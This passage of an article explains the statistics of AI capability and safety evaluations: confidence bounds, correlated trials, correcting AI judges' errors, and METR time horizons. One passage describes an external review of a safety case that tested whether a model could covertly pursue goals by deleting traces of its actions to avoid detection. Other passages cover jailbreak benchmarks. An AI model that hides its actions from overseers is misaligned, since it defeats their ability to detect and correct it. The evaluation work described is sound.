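| Tasks | Attempts per task | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 100 | unlimited | 2.9 |
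| 400 | 1 | 2.5 |

In this case, attempting 400 tasks once each gives a more precise score than attempting 100 tasks any number of times. But building a new task can cost far more than rerunning an old one, as it did with Zero Energy.

Reruns help more when evaluators compare two models on the same tasks. The same tasks tend to be hard for similar models, so much of the luck in choosing tasks cancels out. Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If evaluators ignore that both models answered the same problems, a difference must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. If they compare the models problem by problem and average over many attempts, 2 to 4 points is enough. Such comparisons are useful for checking whether a new model is more capable than one already on the market.

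When people only care about one task, the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy. If the runs were independent, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on that network, with that setup, is above 78%. But Zero Energy gives us a sample of only one for judging well-secured company networks in general, however many times the model is run on it.

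An AI judge adds its own variation, because it may give the same answer different marks on different occasions. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) attributes 44.7% of the variance in its judge scores to this inconsistency. Averaging repeated marks reduces it. But a judge may also consistently favour one model's answers, perhaps because of their style. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that adding tasks can't remove this error, because the judge has the same preference on every task.

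Anand used 350,000 judgments to measure reliability, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. On MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots, two judges marking 30 items reached a reliability of 0.75, while one judge needed 77 items to do the same. One judge could not reach 0.80, a common standard, with any number of items. Having the judge choose between two answers, instead of marking each separately, nearly eliminated this problem, but a model then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

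| Source of variation | More attempts per task | More tasks | More judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the evaluators chose | No help | Reduces it | No help |
| How the model answered this time | Reduces it | Reduces it | No help |
| How the judge marked this time | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| A judge's consistent preference for one model | No help | No help | Reduces it |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) traces 73% of the variance on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, to the judges. Adding more judges helps only if they don't all share the same preference.

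Evaluators should also check that each repeat request produces a new response. In Anand's study, a server that stored earlier replies at first answered 99.8% of the repeat requests with exact copies. The judges would have looked perfectly consistent if Anand had not recorded an identifier for each response.

### What zero successes can show

A model that fails every attempt at a dangerous task may still be able to do it occasionally. If its true success rate is *p* and it makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. With a success rate of 1%, a model has about a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row.

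To find a 95% upper bound, we look for the success rate at which a run of *n* failures would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the exact binomial bound for zero successes at any confidence level. After 100 failed attempts, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 2.95%. The rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 3%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The approximation is a little too high for small samples. After 10 failures, it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

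Zero successes in 100 independent trials are compatible with a success rate of nearly 3%. One success in 100 would raise this upper bound to about 4.7% and show that the model can do the task.

Showing that a model's success rate is below a low threshold takes many trials. Even with no successes, it takes 299 attempts to put the 95% upper bound on the success rate below 1%. Requiring zero successes would also often reject a model that is well below the threshold, since one with a true success rate of 0.2% has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 attempts.

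Evaluators can allow for a few successes by planning a larger test. *KinyaMed* (2026) does this for a medical test set meant to show that fewer than 1% of critical cases get labelled as routine. Under its slightly stricter standard, 368 cases without an error would be enough. The closer a model is to the threshold, the more cases it takes to show which side it is on. If the true error rate is 0.2%, the test needs 720 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 1%, and if the true rate is 0.5%, it needs 2,470.

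According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a test that sends a model harmful requests can be large enough to put an upper bound on the model's rate of harmful answers but much too small to compare two models. If a model gave no harmful answers to 400 independent requests, the upper bound on its rate would be about 0.75%. But HarmBench, which has 400 requests, would have only an 18.7% chance of detecting that a new model's rate was 0.5% when the old model's was 1%. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 requests for each model.

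### Related tasks count for less

The 3% bound assumes that the 100 trials are independent. But evaluators might run ten attempts at each of ten tasks, or write ten variants of each of ten problems. A model that doesn't know the technique needed for one variant will probably fail the other nine, so those nine failures add little information.

Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and ρ (rho) measures how similar the results within a group are. Rho is 0 if results from the same group are no more alike than results from different groups, and 1 if every trial in a group has the same outcome. The effective sample size is the total number of trials divided by the design effect.

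With ten trials per group and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 100 trials are equivalent to about 53 independent ones, so the upper bound after zero successes is about 5.5% instead of 3%. If ρ were 0.5, they would be equivalent to only 18, and the bound would be about 15%. These bounds are approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, not the exact chance of seeing no successes.

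The correlation between attempts at the same task can be much higher than 0.1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed half of its attempts at each task with mixed results, the correlation would be about 0.67. Six attempts at one task, METR's usual number, would then give about as much information as 1.4 independent trials.

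Groups of related questions have a similar effect. Miller looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On another reading test, RACE-H, the same adjustment changed the standard error by only 10%.

If a model fails everything, evaluators can't estimate ρ from its results, because the results don't vary. They have to assume a value, perhaps from easier tasks or a more capable model, and should report how the bound changes under other assumptions.

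### Testing whether a capability is absent

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluators first choose a threshold, such as a 5% success rate. They then assume that the model's rate is at or above the threshold, and reject that hypothesis only if the results would be very unlikely if it were true. "Absent" therefore means that the rate is below the threshold, and the model may still succeed occasionally.

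This puts the burden of proof on whoever says the capability is absent. Twenty failures in a row, for instance, leave an upper bound of about 14% on the success rate, so they can't establish that the rate is below 5%. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results were underpowered, meaning the tests were too small to have a good chance of establishing that rates were below the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The models may still have lacked the capabilities.

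#### Stopping early

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also propose a sequential probability ratio test, in which evaluators look at the results after every trial and stop once the evidence is strong enough. They calculate that this needs up to 40% fewer trials on average if the capability is absent.

Suppose evaluators want to distinguish a success rate of 10%, which they consider dangerous, from a rate of 2%, and accept a 5% risk of error in each direction. After each trial, they update a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the results so far are at a 10% success rate as at 2%. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and a success multiplies it by 0.10/0.02, or 5. They conclude the capability is absent if the ratio falls below 1/19, and treat it as present if the ratio rises above 19.

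A model that always fails would reach the lower limit after 35 trials. It would take about 19 failures to offset each success. If the true rate is 2%, the test would take about 52 trials on average, about 40% fewer than the 89 needed by a test with a fixed number of trials and the same error rates. An unlucky sequence could still take more than 89 trials.

Evaluators have to set these limits in advance. If they calculate an ordinary 95% bound after every trial and stop as soon as it looks low enough, they will wrongly clear more than 5% of models at the threshold. Stopping early also has no advantage if the main constraint is the maximum number of trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that, with the same maximum and the same risk of wrongly clearing a model, a fixed test that uses every trial is at least as likely to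 clear a model that is truly below the threshold.

#### Testing many capabilities

The more capabilities evaluators test, the more likely they are to get at least one wrong result. Suppose a model has ten dangerous capabilities, each exactly at the threshold, and the test for each has an independent 5% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one test misses its capability is about 40%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi provide two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so each of the ten would have to meet a 0.5% standard. After 100 failures, the upper bound for each capability would be 5.2% instead of 3%. The Simes correction ranks the tests by p-value (the chance of results at least this favourable if the capability were at the threshold) and compares the smallest with 0.5%, the next with 1%, and so on up to 5%. The Simes correction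 is less strict, but by itself it only supports the conclusion that at least one of the ten capabilities is absent.

Whether to correct for running ten tests depends on the decision. A developer that relaxes its safeguards only if the model passes all ten tests doesn't need a correction, because a model with even one of the capabilities has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. A report that makes ten separate claims of absence needs a correction if readers will rely on each claim.

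### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizons are a good example of how much can depend on a few tasks and on the choice of statistical model. To calculate one, METR has a model attempt each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

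METR estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model often fails, and it had few of those for a model this capable. METR (2026) reported in January that 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take humans eight hours or more, and that it had timed humans on only five of these and estimated the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval is well beyond anything METR tested. METR describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with this suite. It has since added much longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable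 Tasks* (2026).

The estimates can also change without any new data. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. The software had penalized large values of β, which made the curves slightly too flat. A very capable model passes most of the tasks, so its curve falls to 50% only near or beyond the longest tasks in the data. A flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which inflates the time horizon.

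METR then tried other changes to the analysis. Their effects were largest for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at that point.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Failures on tasks under 15 minutes changed to successes | 9 hours |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7.2 hours |
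| Public tasks left out and lengths adjusted | 5.3 hours |

Changing failures to successes was only a demonstration, but it shortened the time horizon even though it improved the model's record. The original curve had to be fairly flat to account for occasional failures on very easy tasks. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. The drop from leaving out public tasks came almost entirely from RE-Bench, which contributes only five tasks to the suite. METR had no evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 had memorised them and thought its high scores on them were probably genuine.

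*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports a published interval of 5 to 66 hours for the model, which includes all of these estimates. The 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, from two months earlier, and Lee notes that nobody could tell whether this was a real acceleration or a statistical artefact. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the models attempt the same tasks. But METR (2026) sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

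### What a confidence interval leaves out

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated studies, if its assumptions hold. METR calculates its intervals by sampling with replacement, first from its groups of related tasks, then from the tasks within each group, and then from the attempts at each task. It refits the curve to each new sample and uses the spread of the results to set the interval. The interval therefore allows for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's attempts, and for the fact that some tasks are related.

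It doesn't allow for errors in the task lengths. METR estimates that 80% of timed attempts by people are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are particularly likely to be overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction reduces the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but METR is very unsure of the size of this effect and can't rule out that it is zero.

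The interval also applies only to the kinds of task METR sampled, which are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR used the same method on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen, it found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. An interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for software tasks does not measure how long a laboratory task the model could help with.

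Prompts and settings can shift a whole set of results in the same direction. Jo and Wilson represent these shifts by adding separate terms to a model's score, one each for the wording of the question, the model's settings and the surrounding context. If evaluators use one wording throughout, repeated runs may agree closely and all be too low. Evaluators can measure this effect only by varying the wording, for example by giving the model several versions of each question and including the differences between versions in the uncertainty.

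A larger sample doesn't correct a systematic error. On the HAL leaderboard, unfinished grading produced an accuracy of 30%, and regrading raised it to 43%. With 10,000 independent conversations and the same fault, the 95% interval would have been about 29% to 31%, which excludes 43%.

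## How can the errors of an automated grader be measured and corrected?

Evaluators measure a grader's systematic errors by comparing its grades with trusted labels, usually from human experts, on a sample of answers. Once they know how often the grader errs in each direction, they can estimate the true rate from the rate it reports.

### Measuring a grader against trusted labels

Evaluators estimate the grader's sensitivity as the share of answers people labelled positive that the grader also marked positive. They estimate its specificity as the share of answers people labelled negative that the grader also marked negative.

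In *Grading the Grader*, Zheng and Hsu (2026) had an AI data-analysis system answer 153 numerical questions. A person read the full record of each attempt and found 72 answers correct and 81 incorrect. Zheng and Hsu then compared several automated graders' verdicts with these labels.

| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Sensitivity | Wrong answers accepted | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
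| Program that takes the last number in the output | 19 of 72 | 26% | 0 of 81 | 12% |
| Program that searches near keywords from the question | 62 of 72 | 86% | 0 of 81 | 41% |
| The keyword program, with an AI judge rechecking its rejections | 70 of 72 | 97% | 0 of 81 | 46% |

The true score was 47%, so the worst grader missed about three-quarters of the system's successes. None of the graders accepted a wrong answer, but they were tested on only 81 wrong answers, so the true rate of wrongful acceptance could be as high as 3.6%. One person supplied all the labels and could see the automated grades during part of the work, which may have made the graders look more accurate than they were.

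A grader can be right about most criteria and still miss every failure. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), two investment bankers checked AI agents' financial work against 2,464 criteria, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The work met 66.3% of the criteria, so a grader that always answered "met" would be 66.3% accurate without detecting any failures.

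Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, can be used to detect a grader that always gives the same answer or guesses at random. Such a grader has a J of 0, while a perfect grader has a J of 1.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose an AI judge flags hazardous answers. Let θ be the true share of answers that are hazardous and *p* the share that the judge flags. Some flags are correct and others are false alarms on safe answers, so on average

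p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = (1 − specificity) + θ × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for AI judges.

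The second equation shows that an imperfect judge flags a share of answers equal to 1 − specificity even when none are hazardous. Each percentage point of hazardous answers then raises the flagged share by only J points. The raw score therefore tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the switch from overstating to understating comes at a true rate of 75%.

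### An example from the MLCommons benchmark

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, tests how well models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the error rates of the group of AI judges that grades the answers. The judges passed 16.4% of the answers that humans had labelled hazardous and flagged 37.9% of those labelled safe, which gives a sensitivity of 83.6% and a specificity of 62.1%. The team tuned the judges to reduce misses because it considered them more serious than false alarms.

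This benchmark grades harmful compliance, not capability. An answer counts as hazardous if it gives real help in doing harm or, in most categories, if it merely endorses the harmful behaviour, so a model can give a hazardous answer without any dangerous skill. The same arithmetic works for a judge of capability, such as one that decides whether a laboratory protocol is workable, but evaluators would have to measure that judge's error rates separately.

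Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 5% are hazardous. With the MLCommons error rates, we would expect these results:

| | Hazardous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 42 | 360 | 402 |
| Not flagged | 8 | 590 | 598 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The judges flag about 40% of the answers, eight times the true rate, and only about one flag in ten is correct. The correction recovers the true rate:

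θ = (0.402 + 0.621 − 1) / (0.836 + 0.621 − 1) = 0.023 / 0.457 ≈ 5%

It recovers only the overall rate, and can't tell us which 42 of the 402 flags are correct.

The result also depends heavily on the specificity figure, because the numerator is a small difference between large numbers. If the judges still flag 40.2% of answers, the corrected rate changes as follows.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected hazardous rate |
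|---|---|
| 60% | 0.4% |
| 62.1% | 5.0% |
| 64% | 8.8% |

An error of two percentage points in the specificity estimate could make the model look almost harmless or nearly twice as bad as it is. Sensitivity affects the result much less. If it were 90% instead of 83.6%, the corrected rate would be 4.4%.

Nobody knows these judges' specificity to within two points. Maple and colleagues estimated both error rates from 859 labelled answers. Even if all 859 had been safe, specificity would have a 95% margin of error of about three points either way, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to 11%. The real margin is wider, because some answers were hazardous and all came from 15 underlying requests.

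### How uncertain is a corrected rate?

Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for errors in the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / J²

Here Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, *n* is the number of answers that only the judge graded, and *m₀* and *m₁* are the numbers of safe and hazardous answers with human labels. The first term is easy to shrink by having the judge grade more answers, but the other two shrink only with more human labels. Dividing by J² magnifies all three terms, nearly fivefold for the MLCommons judges.

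The 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of this variance. Lee and colleagues also add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count, which makes the interval more reliable with small samples. They simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. Their interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an ordinary interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors canceled out.

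#### Choosing which answers to label

Evaluators can sometimes choose how many answers of each type to label. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each, using them to get rough error rates, and then dividing the remaining labels in the ratio

m₀ / m₁ = (1/p − 1) × √(false alarm rate / miss rate)

This rule assumes that the judge is fairly accurate. Putting different splits into the variance formula shows that the split it gives isn't the best one for a judge as poor as the MLCommons one. The table assumes 10,000 judged answers, 400 human labels and a true hazardous rate of 5%.

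| Split of the 400 labels | Approximate 95% margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 200 safe, 200 hazardous | ±14 |
| 277 safe, 123 hazardous (the rule above) | ±12 |
| 380 safe, 20 hazardous | ±10.5 |

When hazardous answers are rare, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from specificity, so most of the labels should go to safe answers. But even the best of these splits between safe and hazardous answers leaves a range from zero to about 15%.

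#### When to do without the judge

Evaluators could instead ignore the judge and have people label 400 randomly chosen answers. The margin of error would then be about ±2 points, much smaller than that of the corrected rate, which uses the same number of human labels plus 10,000 machine grades.

Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected AI judge beats human labels alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and the true rate is 50%, both must be at least about 85%. By the same formula, at a true rate of 5%, both must be at least about 96%. They also tested seven AI judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

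### Combining many machine grades with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels to estimate how far off the judge is on average, without estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Suppose the judge flags 40.2% of 10,000 answers. People then label a random sample of 400 and find that 5% are hazardous, while the judge flags 40.25% of the same sample. The judge's rate is 35.25 points too high on the sample, and subtracting that from 40.2% gives an estimate that about 5% of all 10,000 answers are hazardous.

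Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with a refinement called PPI++, which can be written as

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

If the judge flags more of the sample than of the other answers, the sample probably contains unusually many hazardous answers, so the second term lowers the estimate. The number λ (lambda) controls the size of this adjustment. With λ = 1 the method is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. PPI++ picks the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance. For the MLCommons judges in this example, that value would be about 0.09.

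The next table compares the methods when people label 400 randomly chosen answers, the judge grades 10,000 others, and the true rate is 5%. The second judge is hypothetical, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| Method | Margin with the MLCommons judges | Margin with the better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | ±10.5 points | ±2.5 points |
| Ordinary PPI | ±4.9 points | ±2.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±2.1 points | ±2.1 points |
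| PPI++ | ±2.1 points | ±1.6 points |

With enough labels, PPI++ does at least as well as human labels alone, because it can reduce λ towards zero. But it gains little from a poor judge, and even the better judge narrows the margin by only about a quarter.

Chen and colleagues found a similar ranking on real votes from Chatbot Arena, using 40 to 50 human labels for each pair of models. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide on average. Those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, so they gave almost no information.

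Rogan-Gladen can reuse old labels, whereas PPI requires the labelled answers to be a random sample of the kind being graded. If evaluators applied PPI with an existing set of labels in which half of the answers are hazardous, perhaps because someone deliberately collected difficult cases, the MLCommons judges would flag about 61% of that set and appear to overstate the rate by only 11 points. For a model whose true rate is 5%, the judges would flag 40% of answers, and subtracting 11 points would give a corrected rate of 29%. As Lee and colleagues show, Rogan-Gladen avoids this bias, but only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for the old answers and the new ones.

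### When correction fails

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested these corrections on questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. An AI judge, Mistral Large, read their reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judge's errors and the rest to test the corrections. These are the results for Gemma 3, with 95% intervals in brackets.

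| Estimate of Gemma 3's accuracy | Biology | Maths | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 73.8% | 33.4% |
| Judge's raw score | 69.9% | 77.6% | 72.3% |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates measured on Gemma 3 | 57.5% (0–100%) | 72.0% (59–83%) | 1.9% (0–38%) |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates measured on Qwen 2.5 | 24.4% (0–44%) | 66.8% (57–75%) | 35.1% (0–65%) |
| PPI++, labels from Gemma 3 | 80.6% (76–86%) | 74.2% (70–78%) | 37.0% (32–42%) |

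#### The judge is hardly better than chance

On Gemma 3's biology answers, the judge had a J of 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so it may have been no better than guessing. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so with a J of 0.09, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes 11 points in the corrected rate. This is why the interval in the table runs from 0 to 100%, even though Fiedler had labels for more than 200 biology questions.

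Before correcting an automated grader's results, evaluators should measure its Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one), with a confidence interval. If J is close to zero, more machine grades won't help. Evaluators can find a better grader or use PPI++, which in this case relies almost entirely on the human labels. Whichever method they use, they should also make a weaker claim.

#### Error rates change from one model to the next

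Reusing a judge's error rates from one model to correct another model's score saves on expensive labelling, but it can make the score much less accurate. In biology, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, recognised 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. When Fiedler used the error rates from Qwen to correct Gemma 3's score, it fell from 69.9% to 24.4%. The raw score was about 7 points too low, and the corrected score was 52 points too low.

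The comparison between the models was also wrong. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen in biology, but the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. An evaluator who compared a new model with an old one this way would have confidently picked the wrong one as more capable.

The remedy is to label some answers from every model and compare the judge's J between them. J clearly differed in biology. However, a small difference doesn't prove that the models can safely share error rates. In maths, J didn't differ significantly between the models, and their true accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. The shared correction nevertheless put Gemma 3 about 9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero. Labelling answers from every model doesn't guarantee an accurate comparison either.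 PPI++ correctly put Gemma 3 ahead in biology, but by 14 points instead of 5.

A judge's error rates can also differ between its labelled sample and real use. The MLCommons judges flagged 11.08% of answers to plain requests in the benchmark's main run, and 18.65% of answers to jailbreaks. But judges with the published error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of answers, even if all were safe. Putting 18.65% into the correction gives an impossible hazardous rate of −42%.

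So the published error rates can't describe how the judges performed in the main run. The labelled sample came from a different mix of models and requests, and may have contained more hard-to-grade answers. Maple and colleagues warn that the benchmark's absolute rates are imprecise and that the judges' errors may vary between models and attacks. They consider the judges stable enough for ranking models, but that depends on the errors being similar across models. To correct the main results, they would need human labels for a random sample of answers from the main run, with plain requests and jailbreaks sampled separately.

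A small negative result can be due to chance, and Lee and colleagues cut off their intervals at zero. A result as low as −42% means the error rates are wrong, and replacing it with zero would hide the problem.

#### The corrected rate is worse than the raw one

A correction can make an estimate worse even if the judge's error rates don't change. If 65% of a model's answers were hazardous, the MLCommons judges would flag about 68%, because their misses and false alarms nearly cancel out at that rate. Correcting this roughly 3-point error with 50 labelled answers of each type would introduce a standard error of about 9 points.

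Relying on raw scores by default is still risky. In law, the judge put Gemma 3's accuracy at 72.3% when it was 33.4%, while the PPI++ estimate was within 4 points of the true figure. Evaluators can use the labelled sample to estimate both the judge's bias and the uncertainty that a correction would add. If the added uncertainty is larger than the bias, they need more labels or a method that depends less on the judge. Fiedler recommends reporting the method used, the number of labels and the error rates estimated from them, and warns against picking whichever method gives the most favourable result.

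#### The judge flags nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders. An automated gate was supposed to fail any test conversation that went wrong. It failed none of the 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them, including problems with order confirmations and the contents of customers' carts.

No correction can recover those defects from the gate's output. If the gate flags nothing, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero when specificity is 100% and negative when it is lower. If the gate can't detect defects at all, its sensitivity is zero, and at 100% specificity the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

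A hacking test with no recorded successes has the same weakness. After 100 recorded failures, the 95% upper bound of about 3% applies only to the rate of successes that the grader would recognise. If the grader recognised 26% of successes, as the weakest grader in Zheng and Hsu's study did, the upper bound on the real success rate would be about 11%. If it recognised none, the test would not put any upper bound on that rate.

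Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to how the system was connected. An AI judge detected many of the defects. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate did not use those notes and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule. The judge's scoring form also lacked suitable categories, so 113 of its 114 notes about confirmations and carts went under "brand voice". Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. Until someone does that and measures the gate's sensitivity again, people have to read the transcripts.

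## How far should one result move belief?

A positive result from an imperfect signal should raise the probability that a model has a dangerous capability. How far it should rise depends on the signal's error rates and on how likely the capability seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20%, for example, is odds of 0.20/0.80, or 0.25. The rule is

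odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the capability is present divided by its probability if the capability is absent. For a positive result, it equals sensitivity / (1 − specificity). For a negative result, it equals (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

In the earlier example, the signal has 85% sensitivity and 70% specificity, and the prior is 20%. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.85/0.30, or about 2.8, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.71, a probability of about 41%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.15/0.70, or about 0.21, so the odds fall to 0.054, a probability of about 5%. Counting the 100 imaginary models gives the same answers: 17 of the 41 with positive results had the capability, and so did 3 of the 59 with negative results.

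In this example, the model probably lacks the capability even after a positive result, because models without it are four times as common as models with it and set off the signal fairly often. The next table shows what a better signal would do, starting from the same 20% prior.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
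| 85% | 70% | 41% | 5% |
| 95% | 70% | 44% | 2% |
| 85% | 95% | 81% | 4% |

Raising specificity makes positive results much more convincing, while raising sensitivity mainly makes negative results more convincing. Evaluators who want to rule a capability out should therefore raise sensitivity, even if that causes some false alarms.

A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 is equally probable whether or not the model has the dangerous capability, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Evaluators can ask how close a result is to this point without exact numbers. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) did this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The argument relied partly on the model's poor results in tests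 of stealth, one of which required it to alter or delete traces of what it had done and avoid later detection. A very stealthy model should have done much better on that test, so the reviewers considered the failure fairly good evidence for DeepMind's argument. They gave less weight to failure on a long strategy task, because a stealthy model that was bad at planning would probably have failed it too.

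### What a clean result shows about rare behaviour

Evaluators often send a model hundreds of harmful requests and report that it never gave a harmful answer. Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs calculates how much this should reassure anyone in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint with no other authors. She compares two hypotheses about a model: it gives harmful answers at some elevated rate *p*, or it gives them at half that rate, which counts as acceptable. If the model gives no harmful answers to *n* independent requests, the likelihood ratio is

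[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

Kaur's main example uses 520 requests, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench. The table gives the likelihood ratios for a clean result and for exactly one harmful answer. As before, the probabilities that the model has the elevated rate start from 20%.

| Elevated rate | Clean result: likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards | One harmful answer: likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
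|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 2% | 0.15 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 6% | 0.54 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 16% | 1.54 | 28% |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 19.6% | 1.95 | 33% |

If the elevated rate is 1%, we would expect a model with that rate to give about five harmful answers, so seeing none is strong evidence that the model doesn't have it. If the elevated rate is 0.01%, the test hardly distinguishes a model with that rate from an acceptable one, because the first has a 95% chance of a clean result and the second has a 97% chance.

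A clean result is the most reassuring one this test can produce. Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds on a given testing budget. A larger test can raise the ceiling, but reanalysing the same results can't. For a clean result to cut the odds tenfold, the test needs 458 requests if the elevated rate is 1%, about 4,600 if it is 0.1%, and about 46,000 if it is 0.01%. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the practical limit. At that size, a clean result can't even halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1 in 72,000. A stricter scoring rule that also counted borderline answers might help, because it would measure a more common behaviour.

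#### When one failure outweighs a clean result

A clean result and a single harmful answer carry equally strong evidence, in opposite directions, when the elevated rate is approximately

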